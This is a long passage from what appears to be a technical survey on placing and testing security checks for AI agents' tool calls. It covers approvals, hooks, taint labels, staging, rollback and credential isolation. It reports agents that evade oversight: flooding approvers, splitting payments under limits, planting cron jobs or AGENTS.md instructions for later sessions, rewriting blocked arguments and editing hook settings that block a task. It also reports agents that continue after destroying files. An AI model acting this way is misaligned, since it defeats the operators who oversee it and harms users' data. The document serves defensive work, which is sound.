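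A stricter rule is to count every attempt as a use of the approval. In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), the system marks the approval as used before the tool runs and does not restore it if the attempt fails. This prevents duplicate actions, but the user has to approve the action again after an ordinary network error.

### How much to ask

Strict binding leads to more requests for approval, and people who receive too many may stop reading them. In Hossen's repositories, an approval tied to all the files a run reads would have needed renewal after 542 of 5,251 changes, or about one in ten, compared with 246 for an approval tied only to the main file. The 296 extra requests come from changes that the simpler check would miss. The share of changes that required renewal ranged from 20 of 1,034 for policy programs to 131 of 277 for small reusable build steps.

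Some requests to renew an approval are unnecessary. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, an approval to send a particular summary doesn't cover an identical summary that the agent produces later. Binding the approval to the summary's contents would avoid the repeat request. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, changing a field that the agent hadn't read invalidated an approval. Binding the approval only to the facts that the decision depended on, as in the refund example, would prevent this.

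Kodathala and colleagues modelled an approver who becomes more likely to approve with each request. In the model, 62% of attacks got through when the approver was never asked, 35% when asked about every action, and 31% when asked only about amounts and new payees. The exact figures depend on assumptions about fatigue and do not describe real people.

For repeated actions, a standing approval can fix most of a call's fields and leave a few open. ASU lets the user approve similar payments to the same recipient, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time and number of uses. In the simulations, this reduced the rate of one kind of attack from 20% to 0% for an attentive approver but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because a single mistaken approval also covered later uses.

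An agent can also deliberately wear down the approver by flooding them with requests. In five of the audited runtimes, a single response from the model could create 20 approval requests. ASU allows one open request per session, merges duplicates and blocks the agent after three refusals. Even so, flooding succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details.

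A rule that requires approval only for large payments has another weakness, because an agent can split a large payment into several small ones. In the simulations, this always worked when the policy checked each payment separately, but never worked when the policy also limited the total paid over ten minutes.

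## Catching effects that appear later or in another process

Even if the approved command runs unchanged and only once, the harm can come from a program the agent never started. Suppose a user lets a coding agent add a line to the crontab, a file that lists commands for the computer to run on a schedule. The write changes only text, but an hour later cron, the system's scheduler, runs the command on that line. The agent makes no tool call at that moment, so a dispatch hook has nothing to inspect.

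An agent can cause later effects in the same way by writing to other files it is permitted to change. A test server may run a build file after the agent's changes reach it, often with credentials that the agent never had. Many coding agents also load an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, when a session starts, so text written in one session can become instructions for the next.

A deployer can treat writes to such files as executions and require approval for them. This works well for crontabs and shell startup files, which an agent rarely needs to change, but less well for build files and tests, which a coding agent edits routinely. For build files and tests, the test server needs its own restrictions, such as running an agent's changes without access to secrets until somebody has reviewed them.

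### Tracing an effect back to its cause

After a delayed effect, an investigator needs to find the model response that led to it. AgentSight, a monitor from August 2025, matches model responses to system events by process, time and arguments. It reads the model's traffic through probes on the encryption library, where the text is still readable. To limit the volume of data, it collects events only from the agent and its descendant processes. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% in tests with Claude Code.

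A scheduled command runs as a descendant of cron, not of the agent, so AgentSight doesn't collect its events. Even if it did, a command delayed by an hour would run long after AgentSight's matching window of at most half a second had closed. Sandbox restrictions that pass from parent to child also don't apply to a process that cron starts, unless cron runs inside the same container.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, attach the connection to the files themselves. Their monitor works as follows:

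1. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives the sending thread a numbered label.
2. Any process that the agent starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe records the label against that file.
4. A process that later opens or executes the file takes on the label, whichever program started it. Network sockets pass labels between processes in a similar way.

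In the first of two case studies, an agent wrote a script and a crontab entry that later opened a connection giving an outsider control of the machine. The label passed from the script to the process that cron started and then to the connection, so AgentLoupe could trace the connection back to the original request.

In the second case, one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md` that made the next session run a harmless test command in response to an ordinary question. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. A language model that reviewed the records gave both cases a threat level of 5, the highest either received, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

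AgentLoupe slowed Claude Code by 4.5% when it read a repository, 8.0% when it wrote code and 7.7% when it compiled a program. On the same machine, AgentSight slowed these tasks by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or loses one, and two successful cases are too few to estimate those rates.

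The labels refer to files on one machine. If the agent uploads a build file to a separate test server, the server receives a copy without the label. To cover that route, the deployer would have to record the session in something that travels with the file, such as the version history.

Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe records events and does not block them, so in the cron case it could explain the connection but not prevent it. A mediating check could use the same labels, for instance to refuse network access to processes that carry an agent's label. A wrong label might then stop a legitimate program, so the unmeasured error rates would matter much more.

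### Harm spread over several calls

Delayed execution separates an action from its effect. Harm can also build up over several calls that are each acceptable on their own. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, part of the public directory of internet addresses. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is the server's access key, and the update lets whoever controls the domain read it.

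The AGATE system checks authority and data origin separately. For authority, it accepts only the operator's settings and approvals that the agent runtime reports, so a statement in a document that the user has already approved all refunds grants no authority. Each approval covers only exact arguments and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

AGATE tracks where text came from by storing fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the files and web pages the agent reads. When a later call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE checks the fields that carry the data for those pieces. It also keeps a list of recent operations and requests approval again when the agent repeats one on the same target. AGATE makes these decisions without a language model.

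AGATE guards against poisoned instructions by saving whatever the agent writes to a protected memory file as a draft. An operator has to approve the draft before later sessions can load it. This covers the runtime's own writing and editing tools, but a shell command that changes the same file needs a separate check.

The tests show how AGATE behaves but don't give a rate of attacks prevented. Zhang and colleagues ran the DNS example without AGATE, and agents on both tested runtimes put a stand-in for the key in the update. The researchers' explanation of how AGATE could match the copied value is based only on AGATE's design. In another scenario, a forged note said that the user had approved permanently deleting emails. AGATE refused a call because of copied text. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and its next call to the simulated deletion tool went through.

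The text matching also interrupted legitimate work. AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight refusals occurred because the agent reused text from a file it was working on, which such tasks often require. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of these tasks failed as a result.

AGATE also depends on what the runtime exposes. On one of the two runtimes, the tested hook could only record its findings. In an earlier audit of a third runtime, OpenClaw, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool finished, and the log contained no event for it.

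### Labels that disappear and labels that spread

The rewritten email request shows that checks which recognise data by its wording can miss it when the wording changes. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), a confidentiality agreement covers "Project Titan", and a model rewrites a sentence about a bug in the project's authentication as "Improved login security". A check that searches for the project's name finds nothing, although the sentence still describes the confidential work.

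*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that tracking must follow data when it is reworded, when it influences the model's decisions and when it persists in memory across sessions. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, detected such flows substantially better than an earlier label-based system on 400 scenarios. However, it analyses runs offline, so it is better suited to audits than to deciding on a pending call.

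The cautious alternative is to assume that everything the model has read influences everything it writes. This preserves every label, but once the model reads a single web page, every later file and message in the session is marked untrusted. The agent then can't do its job under a policy that forbids untrusted data in project files, and if the deployer relaxes the policy to let work continue, the label no longer distinguishes any of those files or messages from the others.

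*AgentKernel* (2026) describes session-wide labels as sound but unusable for this reason, so it gives each item in the agent's memory its own label. An attacker may then write text that obscures an item's source, so that the item gets too weak a label. *AgentKernel* tolerates that risk and adds a second barrier, a separate list of permitted operations kept in the operating system. AgentLoupe instead limits the spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one.

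A system can also keep untrusted text away from the main agent. In *APPA* (2026), a temporary branch of the agent reads the text and returns its answer in a restricted format, and the system then discards the branch. The main agent's label doesn't change. In tests, agents kept 64.2% to 91% utility, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. The format can keep out a paragraph of instructions, but a malicious page can still supply a false value that fits it.

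### Running a command before deciding whether to keep its effects

Most of the checks described so far depend on predicting what an action will do. Staging avoids much of that prediction by running the command on a copy and deciding afterwards which changes to keep. Hempel and colleagues' deferred writes apply the same idea to individual doubtful operations.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 40% of those that made clear whether the user could recover the data, data was permanently lost. People chose to publish these reports, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

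YoloFS is a file system that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent's commands change a file, they then read the changed version, while outside programs continue to read the original. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the changes to the real files.

This design should also stop a scheduled job from starting before the user commits the crontab change. If cron runs outside YoloFS, it reads the original crontab until then, and the changed file appears in the user's review. The design doesn't protect against a service outside YoloFS that changes real files at the agent's request.

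Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, but accepted the changes as a normal part of the task in the other three. One of those three involved a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact in all three cases, but the user would have had to spot the problem in the review, and the experiment did not test whether people do.

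On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of permission requests per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. That count leaves out the final review, which could be lengthy for a large task. The real files may also change before the commit, so the commit needs the same kind of version check as any other write based on an earlier read.

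Rollback instead lets the agent change its working files and restores them if something goes wrong, so it works only when the problem is detected. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) copies the workspace before a risky command and restores it if the command reports an error. It correctly rolled back all 20 failures tested. But it keeps the changes made by a harmful command that reports success, as adding a malicious scheduled job normally does. Copying a workspace of about 250 megabytes lengthened a package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, or by 39%, although the paper gives the overhead as 14.5%.

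*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes rollback much faster by saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model anyway, and restoring one averages 1.86 milliseconds. DeltaBox restores files and running processes together, because a process can otherwise continue with information about files that no longer exist.

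Dong and colleagues built it for training and for agents that explore many possible solutions, so it doesn't judge whether a change is harmful. It also doesn't save files outside the task's repository, so a crontab entry elsewhere in the virtual machine would survive a rollback. The deployer would have to discard the whole machine to remove the entry.

Git can't fully replace such snapshots. In rollback tests in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Git's restore and reset commands each left a median of 73 differences because they don't remove untracked files. Adding a cleanup command removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions.

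Their own system, Cordon, stages a whole task. It keeps file changes in a copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which earlier results each one came from. Before releasing anything, it checks the changes and messages together. If an agent reads a log containing a key, summarises the log and puts the summary in a message to colleagues, Cordon can block the message because the summary came from that log.

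Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the test before they took effect. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late to stop them. Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the stand-ins, so the comparison supports checking a task as a whole but can't be used to rank commercial products. Cordon can't stage changes made by tools whose effects it cannot observe.

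### What nobody can undo

A snapshot can restore a deleted file, but as Yan points out, it can't make an HTTP request "un-sent". DeltaBox doesn't reverse effects on remote services either. The decision to allow a remote request therefore has to come before it is sent, while the decision to keep a file change can wait until after the change is made, if a snapshot can undo it.

| Effect | Can the deployer undo it? | Latest safe moment to decide |
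|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted local file | Yes, if a snapshot includes it | Before discarding the snapshot |
| Scheduled job or instruction file | Yes, until another program uses it | Before other programs can read it |
| Hotel booking | Often, sometimes for a fee | Before the cancellation deadline |
| Sent email | No | Before sending |
| Secret read by the agent | No | Before the read |
| Published secret | No, though revoking a key limits further harm | Before publication |

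YoloFS can ask the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because staging protects only against changes. Once a key is in the model's context, the model's provider may already have it, and discarding the agent's files does not undo that.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines cancellation with delay for actions on remote services. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test of this mechanism, Atomix released none of 500 invalid emails and all 500 valid ones.

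Atomix depends on developers classifying each tool correctly. If a developer wrongly marks a bank transfer as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately. Other people can also see a hotel reservation before Atomix cancels it, and the hotel may keep a fee. Research on long-running agents still rarely includes any kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed.

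While Atomix holds the email, it tells the agent that the message is queued. That is enough if the email is a confirmation, but not if it is a request whose answer the agent needs at once. Hempel and colleagues' deferrals have the same limitation. If a task ends with two emails sent through different services, the first may go out and the second may fail. Atomix can't recall the first, so it reports the incomplete result to the operator.

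## Testing for uncovered paths and choosing a combination of checks

A check can act only on what reaches it. Bhadane and colleagues, who designed a controller for business workflows, say it cannot prevent direct database edits or manual overrides, because those changes never reach it. Before relying on a check, the deployer needs to find out which of the agent's actions bypass it.

### A coverage test

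The deployer can run this test on a copy of the system that has the same settings as the real one:

1. **List every path to an effect.** The list includes anything the agent can start or set up, as well as the tools it calls.
2. **Prepare a harmless action for each path, with its own random label.** The action might create an empty file with the label in its name, or request a page of that name from a test server that the deployer runs.
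3. **Run each action twice.** In the first round the check allows it. In the second, a temporary rule refuses anything that contains the label.
4. **Compare the effects with the check's log.** The record of effects has to come from somewhere else, such as a directory listing, the test server's log or a database's audit trail.

| Path | Labelled action | Common reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | Create the file with the file tool, then with the shell | The hook covers only one of the tools |
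| Tool servers | Call a test tool that writes a labelled record | The agent has a second connection that avoids the proxy |
| Sub-agents | Have a sub-agent create the file | The hook applies only to the parent |
| Startup code | Open a test project whose startup script creates the file | The script runs before the check is ready |
| Background jobs | Schedule a job that creates the file after the session | The system's scheduler starts the job, not the agent |
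| Retries | Make the test server drop its first reply | The second request reuses the first decision |
| Direct credentials | Send a request to a test account from the shell | The service accepts the credential from any program |

If the effect occurs and the log contains no decision about it, the path bypasses the check. If the log contains a refusal but the effect still occurs, the check reacts too late or nothing enforces its decision. If there is neither an effect nor a log entry, the action probably never ran, so the second round is informative only if the first round succeeded.

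Some tests show only partial coverage. If a dispatch hook logs the command that started a script but not the labelled file the script created, the deployer needs another check for the file.

The test covers only the paths on the list. To look for others, the deployer can take every change that the company's services recorded under the agent's credentials during a week of normal use and search for the decision that allowed it. A change without a decision points to an unlisted path. Bhadane and colleagues add that an engineer, not the agent, should maintain the list, and that the deployer should disclose which background workers the controller doesn't govern.

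### Hooks that only appear to work

A hook can appear in the settings, and even in the log, without protecting anything. Users of the code editor Cursor have reported several such cases on its forum.

*Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* describes a hook that refused a command when the user tested the script by hand but allowed it in real use. On Windows, Cursor placed an invisible character before the data it sent to the hook. The script couldn't parse the data, so its error handling defaulted to "allow". In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a hook returned a refusal in malformed JSON. Because the script had exited normally, Cursor ignored the unreadable answer and ran the command.

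In a third report, *sessionEnd hook fires only on window_close after shell-exec teardown*, Cursor logged that it was executing a hook after the part of the editor that runs commands had shut down, so the hook could never start. The coverage test should therefore use real tool calls and look for a recorded decision rather than rely on a log entry for the start of a hook.

A missing hook entry can also be misleading, because Cursor's settings screen keeps only the last 100 hook executions, according to *Unstable Cursor Hooks*. A long test therefore requires the full log file.

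### When a hook crashes or times out

Hooks can crash, hang or lose their network connection. The runtime then either lets the action proceed (fails open) or refuses it (fails closed). For hooks that run a command, Cursor reads the hook's answer if the exit code is 0 and blocks the action if the code is 2. It treats any other code as a hook failure and, by default, lets the action proceed. *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, an independent guide to Claude Code's hooks, reports that a call also proceeds when the operating system kills the hook.

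Some developers choose to fail open, letting the agent continue when a check is unavailable. *Design Decisions* describes hooks that send prompts and responses to an outside scanning service and let everything through if the service is slow or unreachable, because "Security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate". This is defensible if another check would still stop serious harm. Without such a check, anyone who can overload the service can get harmful content past the hooks.

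Failing closed can stop legitimate work. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a Cursor user who had set a hook to fail closed reports that the editor sometimes tried to run the hook before the editor's command service was ready. The hook then failed and the agent couldn't use the shell, in some cases for several minutes.

Whether a failed hook should block the agent's action depends on what the hook guards. A failed check should block a payment, but a failed code formatter shouldn't block anything. Deployers can choose for each hook with `failClosed` in Cursor or `onFailure` in Claude Code (from version 2.1.295). Error handling inside the script can't replace these settings, because a script can't return a refusal after the operating system kills it.

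The deployer can test this by making the hook crash, time out and return a malformed answer, removing its program, and killing it while it runs. After each fault, the agent requests a labelled action, and the deployer checks whether the action took effect.

### Settings the agent must not be able to change

An agent that can edit a hook's settings can remove the hook's entry or narrow the pattern that triggers it. It may do this only because the hook was blocking its task. Cursor reloads its hook files when they change, so such an edit can take effect within the same session.

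Anthropic's *Hooks guide* describes a Claude Code hook that can log or block changes to the settings files. The hook helps against accidental edits, but it is part of the mechanism it protects. Protection is stronger if another user account owns the settings, the hook script and every program the script loads, so that the operating system blocks the agent's writes. The coverage test can confirm this by having the agent try to add a blank line to each file with its file tool, with the shell and through a sub-agent.

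Hook files are also startup code. GitHub's Copilot loads machine-wide policy hooks before all others, and the option that disables hooks doesn't affect them. But Copilot also accepts hooks from files in the repository, including Claude Code's settings files, so anyone who can change the repository may be able to add a program that runs automatically.

An agent that can install plugins or connect to new tool servers may gain new abilities between one call and the next, after somebody has approved it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as a research direction, binding the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its model, instructions, tool list and memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials until somebody authorised the new configuration. An agent whose memory changes at every step would need constant renewals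 unless the fingerprint ignored routine changes. A simpler rule is to repeat the coverage test whenever the tool list changes.

### Two flaws that came before the trust decision

Two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, allowed something to happen before the user had answered whether to trust a project.

The first is the flaw that let project code run early. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the US government's record, attributes it to a bug in the trust dialog. An attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted directory, which is the situation the dialog is meant for. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10.

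The second could leak the user's Anthropic API key, according to GCVE (2026), which republishes official vulnerability records. Settings in a malicious repository could change where Claude Code sent its requests to the model, and Claude Code sent requests before it showed the trust prompt. Version 2.0.65 fixed this.

In the second case the runtime itself sent the data, without any tool call. A dispatch hook would have had nothing to inspect, and a sandbox around shell commands wouldn't have contained the request. An egress proxy around the whole program could have blocked it if the list of approved hosts was narrow.

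The fix for this class of flaw is to run none of a project's code and apply none of its settings until the user has decided whether to trust the project. To test for the flaw, the deployer can open a project whose startup files contain labelled actions, leave the trust question unanswered, and look for the labels on the disk and in the test server's log. The deployer should then answer "no" and look again.

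### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Outside researchers found more ways to cross these boundaries in May 2026 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working attacks on widely used products. Childs (2026) set out the rules for a new coding-agent category in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*. Contestants had to exploit a flaw in the agent during a common use of the product, through something they controlled, such as a web page or a repository. Persuading the model to produce forbidden text didn't count unless it crossed a security boundary. Flaws that worked only in modes without permission prompts didn't count either.

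Attacks succeeded against all three targets: Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) and the posts for the following days list five attempts against Codex. Three succeeded with new flaws, one used a flaw that OpenAI already knew about, and one didn't work in the time allowed. Both recorded attempts against Cursor succeeded. Attacks on Claude Code worked on the first and third days, but one used a flaw that Anthropic already knew about, and Childs lists the other as overlapping with an earlier attempt.

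Expert teams prepared these attacks in advance, so the results don't show how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. But they are a good reason to put at least one barrier outside the product, where a flaw in the agent's own prompts or sandbox can't remove it.

### Keeping credentials outside the agent

Finding every path is difficult, but the deployer can make many of them useless. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, the agent has no credentials for the company's systems. A separate program, the action connector, holds them and must get current permission from the controller before contacting a system. A shell script or background job might still reach the payment service over the network, but the service would reject the request because it lacked a valid credential.

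The deployer then has to find every copy of the credential instead of every path, which is usually easier. Copies may remain in environment variables, configuration files, logs or a browser's saved logins. Issuing a new credential to the connector and revoking the old ones stops forgotten copies from working. A labelled request from the agent's shell should then fail.

This works only for effects that require the credential. An agent needs no password to delete a file it can write to, or to send data to a public website. Administrators' consoles and older programs may also have their own access, and Bhadane and colleagues require these to call the controller or remain outside its guarantee. They support this part of the design with argument alone, since their scripted tests concern approvals that have gone out of date.

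### What each placement sees and costs

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check and consistently find that checks near the model have more context, but those near the resource are harder to avoid. The table combines their comparison with the weaknesses of each method.

| Placement | Sees | Misses | What goes around it | Remaining race | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Task, conversation, proposed call | What the call will do | Hosted tools, clients outside the gateway | Anything that changes before dispatch | Low for fixed rules, seconds for a model |
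| Dispatch hook | Tool, arguments, session | What a started program does | Startup code, scheduled jobs, hook failures | Files and records that change after the decision | Same, plus separate work for each product |
| Tool proxy | Calls to tool servers and their results | What happens inside the server | Built-in tools, direct connections | Changes to the remote record or tool | Low delay, but needs control of connections |
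| System calls | Files, processes, connections | The task unless supplied, remote effects | Programs outside the sandbox | Rewritten arguments and redirected paths, unless the design prevents them | Low for kernel rules, high for a model |
| Egress proxy | Destination, and contents if decrypted | Local damage, disguised data | Other network routes, hosted tools | Changes to the remote record | Upkeep of host lists and certificates |
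| The service's own check | Account, record, current state | The agent's task and what influenced it | Other accounts with the same rights | None, if it checks and acts in one transaction | Changes to the service |

The delay a check adds depends mostly on whether a language model makes the decision. Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, tested a commercial product from Datadog that sends each step to an outside evaluation service. In a demonstration with two tool calls, six evaluations took 10.4 seconds in total. At two seconds per evaluation, checking 200 tool calls once each would add almost seven minutes, while a 50-millisecond check would add 10 seconds.

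Surapani and colleagues suggest a fast route for calls that are clearly low-risk and a slower one for the rest. They warn that an attacker could flood the slow route with borderline requests. If that route fails open when overloaded, the flood also lets calls through unchecked.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose one check misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks the first missed, so together they miss `0.20 × 0.10`, or 2%, of all attacks.

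But the 100 attacks that the second check misses could all be among the 200 that passed the first. Then 100 attacks pass both, the combined miss rate is 10%, and the first check has added nothing. For miss rates `a` and `b`, the general formula is

`P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))`

where `ρ` is the correlation between the two failures. In this example it comes to `0.02 + 0.12ρ`, so a correlation of only 0.25 raises the combined miss rate from 2% to 5%. If the two checks tend to fail on different attacks, the rate can also fall below 2%.

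Results from Joos and Pradel's 340 attacks show that it can be misleading to assume checks miss attacks independently. Drift missed 83.5% of the attacks and LlamaGuard-Prompt missed 84.1%, so under independence the pair would miss 70.2%. But both missed every malicious tool, and Drift also missed every poisoned environment and repository. If each check missed the same attacks when run together as it did alone, the pair would miss between 71.5% and 80.0%. The lower figure assumes that no prompt injection got past both.

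Failures overlap when two checks read the same information or depend on the same model, parser, settings file or kernel. Buying checks from different companies doesn't guarantee that they'll fail independently. According to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, by a researcher who took part in the contest's disclosures, the problems in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had similar origins in the developer tools underneath them.

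The reliable way to find the combined rate is to run the second check on the attacks that passed the first. Even a true rate of 2% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is `1 − 0.98^50`, or about 64%.

False alarms accumulate as well. Two checks that wrongly block 3% and 2% of harmless calls will together block between 3% and 5%.

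### Comparisons between kinds of defence

Published tests are little help in choosing between layers. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation, which limits what an agent's actions can affect, and six on access control, which determines what the agent may do. None compared its own mechanism with one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so a deployer can't tell from these papers which kind would stop more of the same attacks, or how much using both would help.

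The survey also found that none of the eleven papers tested its defence against the known ways around command denylists. The access-control papers assumed that the policy contained no mistakes, and none dealt with an agent that uses its legitimate permissions for something nobody requested. Rashidi infers these gaps from 39 papers and acknowledges that the search wasn't exhaustive.

Joos and Pradel's later experiment partly fills the first gap by testing tool-call checks and system-level checks against the same attacks. The attacks came from one of two collections that Rashidi suggested for such a comparison. But each defence ran alone, so the results don't show how well a combination would work.

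Matsuzaki tested checks in two places against one injected instruction. With Amazon's managed agent service, the check ran inside the function that carries out each tool call. It had no access to the conversation there, but it detected a dummy secret in a tool's result. In an agent whose loop the developer controlled, the checks flagged the attack earlier, when the agent read the bug report containing the instruction. Matsuzaki turned off blocking in both cases, so the attack ran to completion. The demonstration covers only one scenario, comes from a company that sells one of the products, and gives no miss rates that a deployer could combine.

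### An assistant with a few fixed business tools

Suppose a customer service assistant can look up orders, issue refunds and email customers, but can't run code or browse the web. It can act only through those three tools, so the main check belongs in a connector that holds the credentials for all three and validates each call's arguments. The order system should recheck the refund's conditions in the transaction that pays it. A system-call check adds little here, although the tool servers still need ordinary protection.

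Misuse of a permitted tool is harder to prevent. Surapani and colleagues describe a user asking a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, when one invitation contains a request to send salary details to an outside address. A check at the email tool can refuse all outside recipients but can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A check in the runtime can make that distinction if the runtime records that the request came from an invitation. But only the email service can refuse a call that bypassed the runtime, so Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in both places.

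The customer service assistant is an easier case, because the connector can allow emails to the address on the order and hold all others for approval. On a managed platform, the deployer can put such rules in the function that carries out the tool call. Matsuzaki used that function to filter results, but the function can also refuse a call, because it receives the arguments before it does any work.

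### A coding agent with a shell

An agent with a shell can create new paths as it works, so the deployer should start with barriers that don't depend on recognising them. The agent runtime, its local tool servers and a copy of the project can run in a disposable virtual machine. An egress proxy outside the machine limits the destinations of all their connections, including the runtime's connection to the model. The machine should contain no production credentials, and any access it needs to the code repository should be temporary and limited to that project.

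A dispatch hook inside the machine is still useful because it can catch accidental mistakes, request approval for specific actions and explain a refusal to the model. The outer barriers remain if the hook crashes, so the deployer can let minor hooks fail open and have only those that check actions with outside effects fail closed.

If the agent has to repair a real machine, the deployer should add fixed kernel rules for files that no task should touch, and use a model-based system-call check for operations whose safety depends on the task.

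The finished code should leave the virtual machine as a proposed change, and a person should review it before the test server runs it with access to secrets. A reviewer can still miss harmful code.

### A browser agent

A browser agent's most important effects are requests to websites where the user is logged in. The browser usually stores those logins, so the deployer can't easily keep them outside the agent. A separate browser profile limits the exposure if it contains only the accounts needed for the task, each with as few permissions as the site allows. For purchases, the deployer can use a payment card with a low limit, which the bank enforces and no action in the browser can change.

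The next check belongs on the requests the browser sends. If someone has mapped a site's requests to actions, as ceLLMate requires, a policy can allow reading and block deletion. For other sites, the deployer can restrict the agent to a list of domains and require approval before it submits anything that can't be undone. The agent also needs a check just before each click, covering the target and the facts its decision depended on. If the site lets the server enforce a condition on the action, the agent needs that too.

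A system-call check can confine the browser's files and processes but can't distinguish placing an order from running a search. The agent should have no shell, and a single folder for downloads and uploads is usually enough. To test coverage, the deployer can build a site with a harmless labelled form and have the agent submit it by mouse and by keyboard. The deployer should then have a script on the page submit the form after the agent has finished, and send the same label over a WebSocket, because a check that covers only the agent's clicks would miss both.
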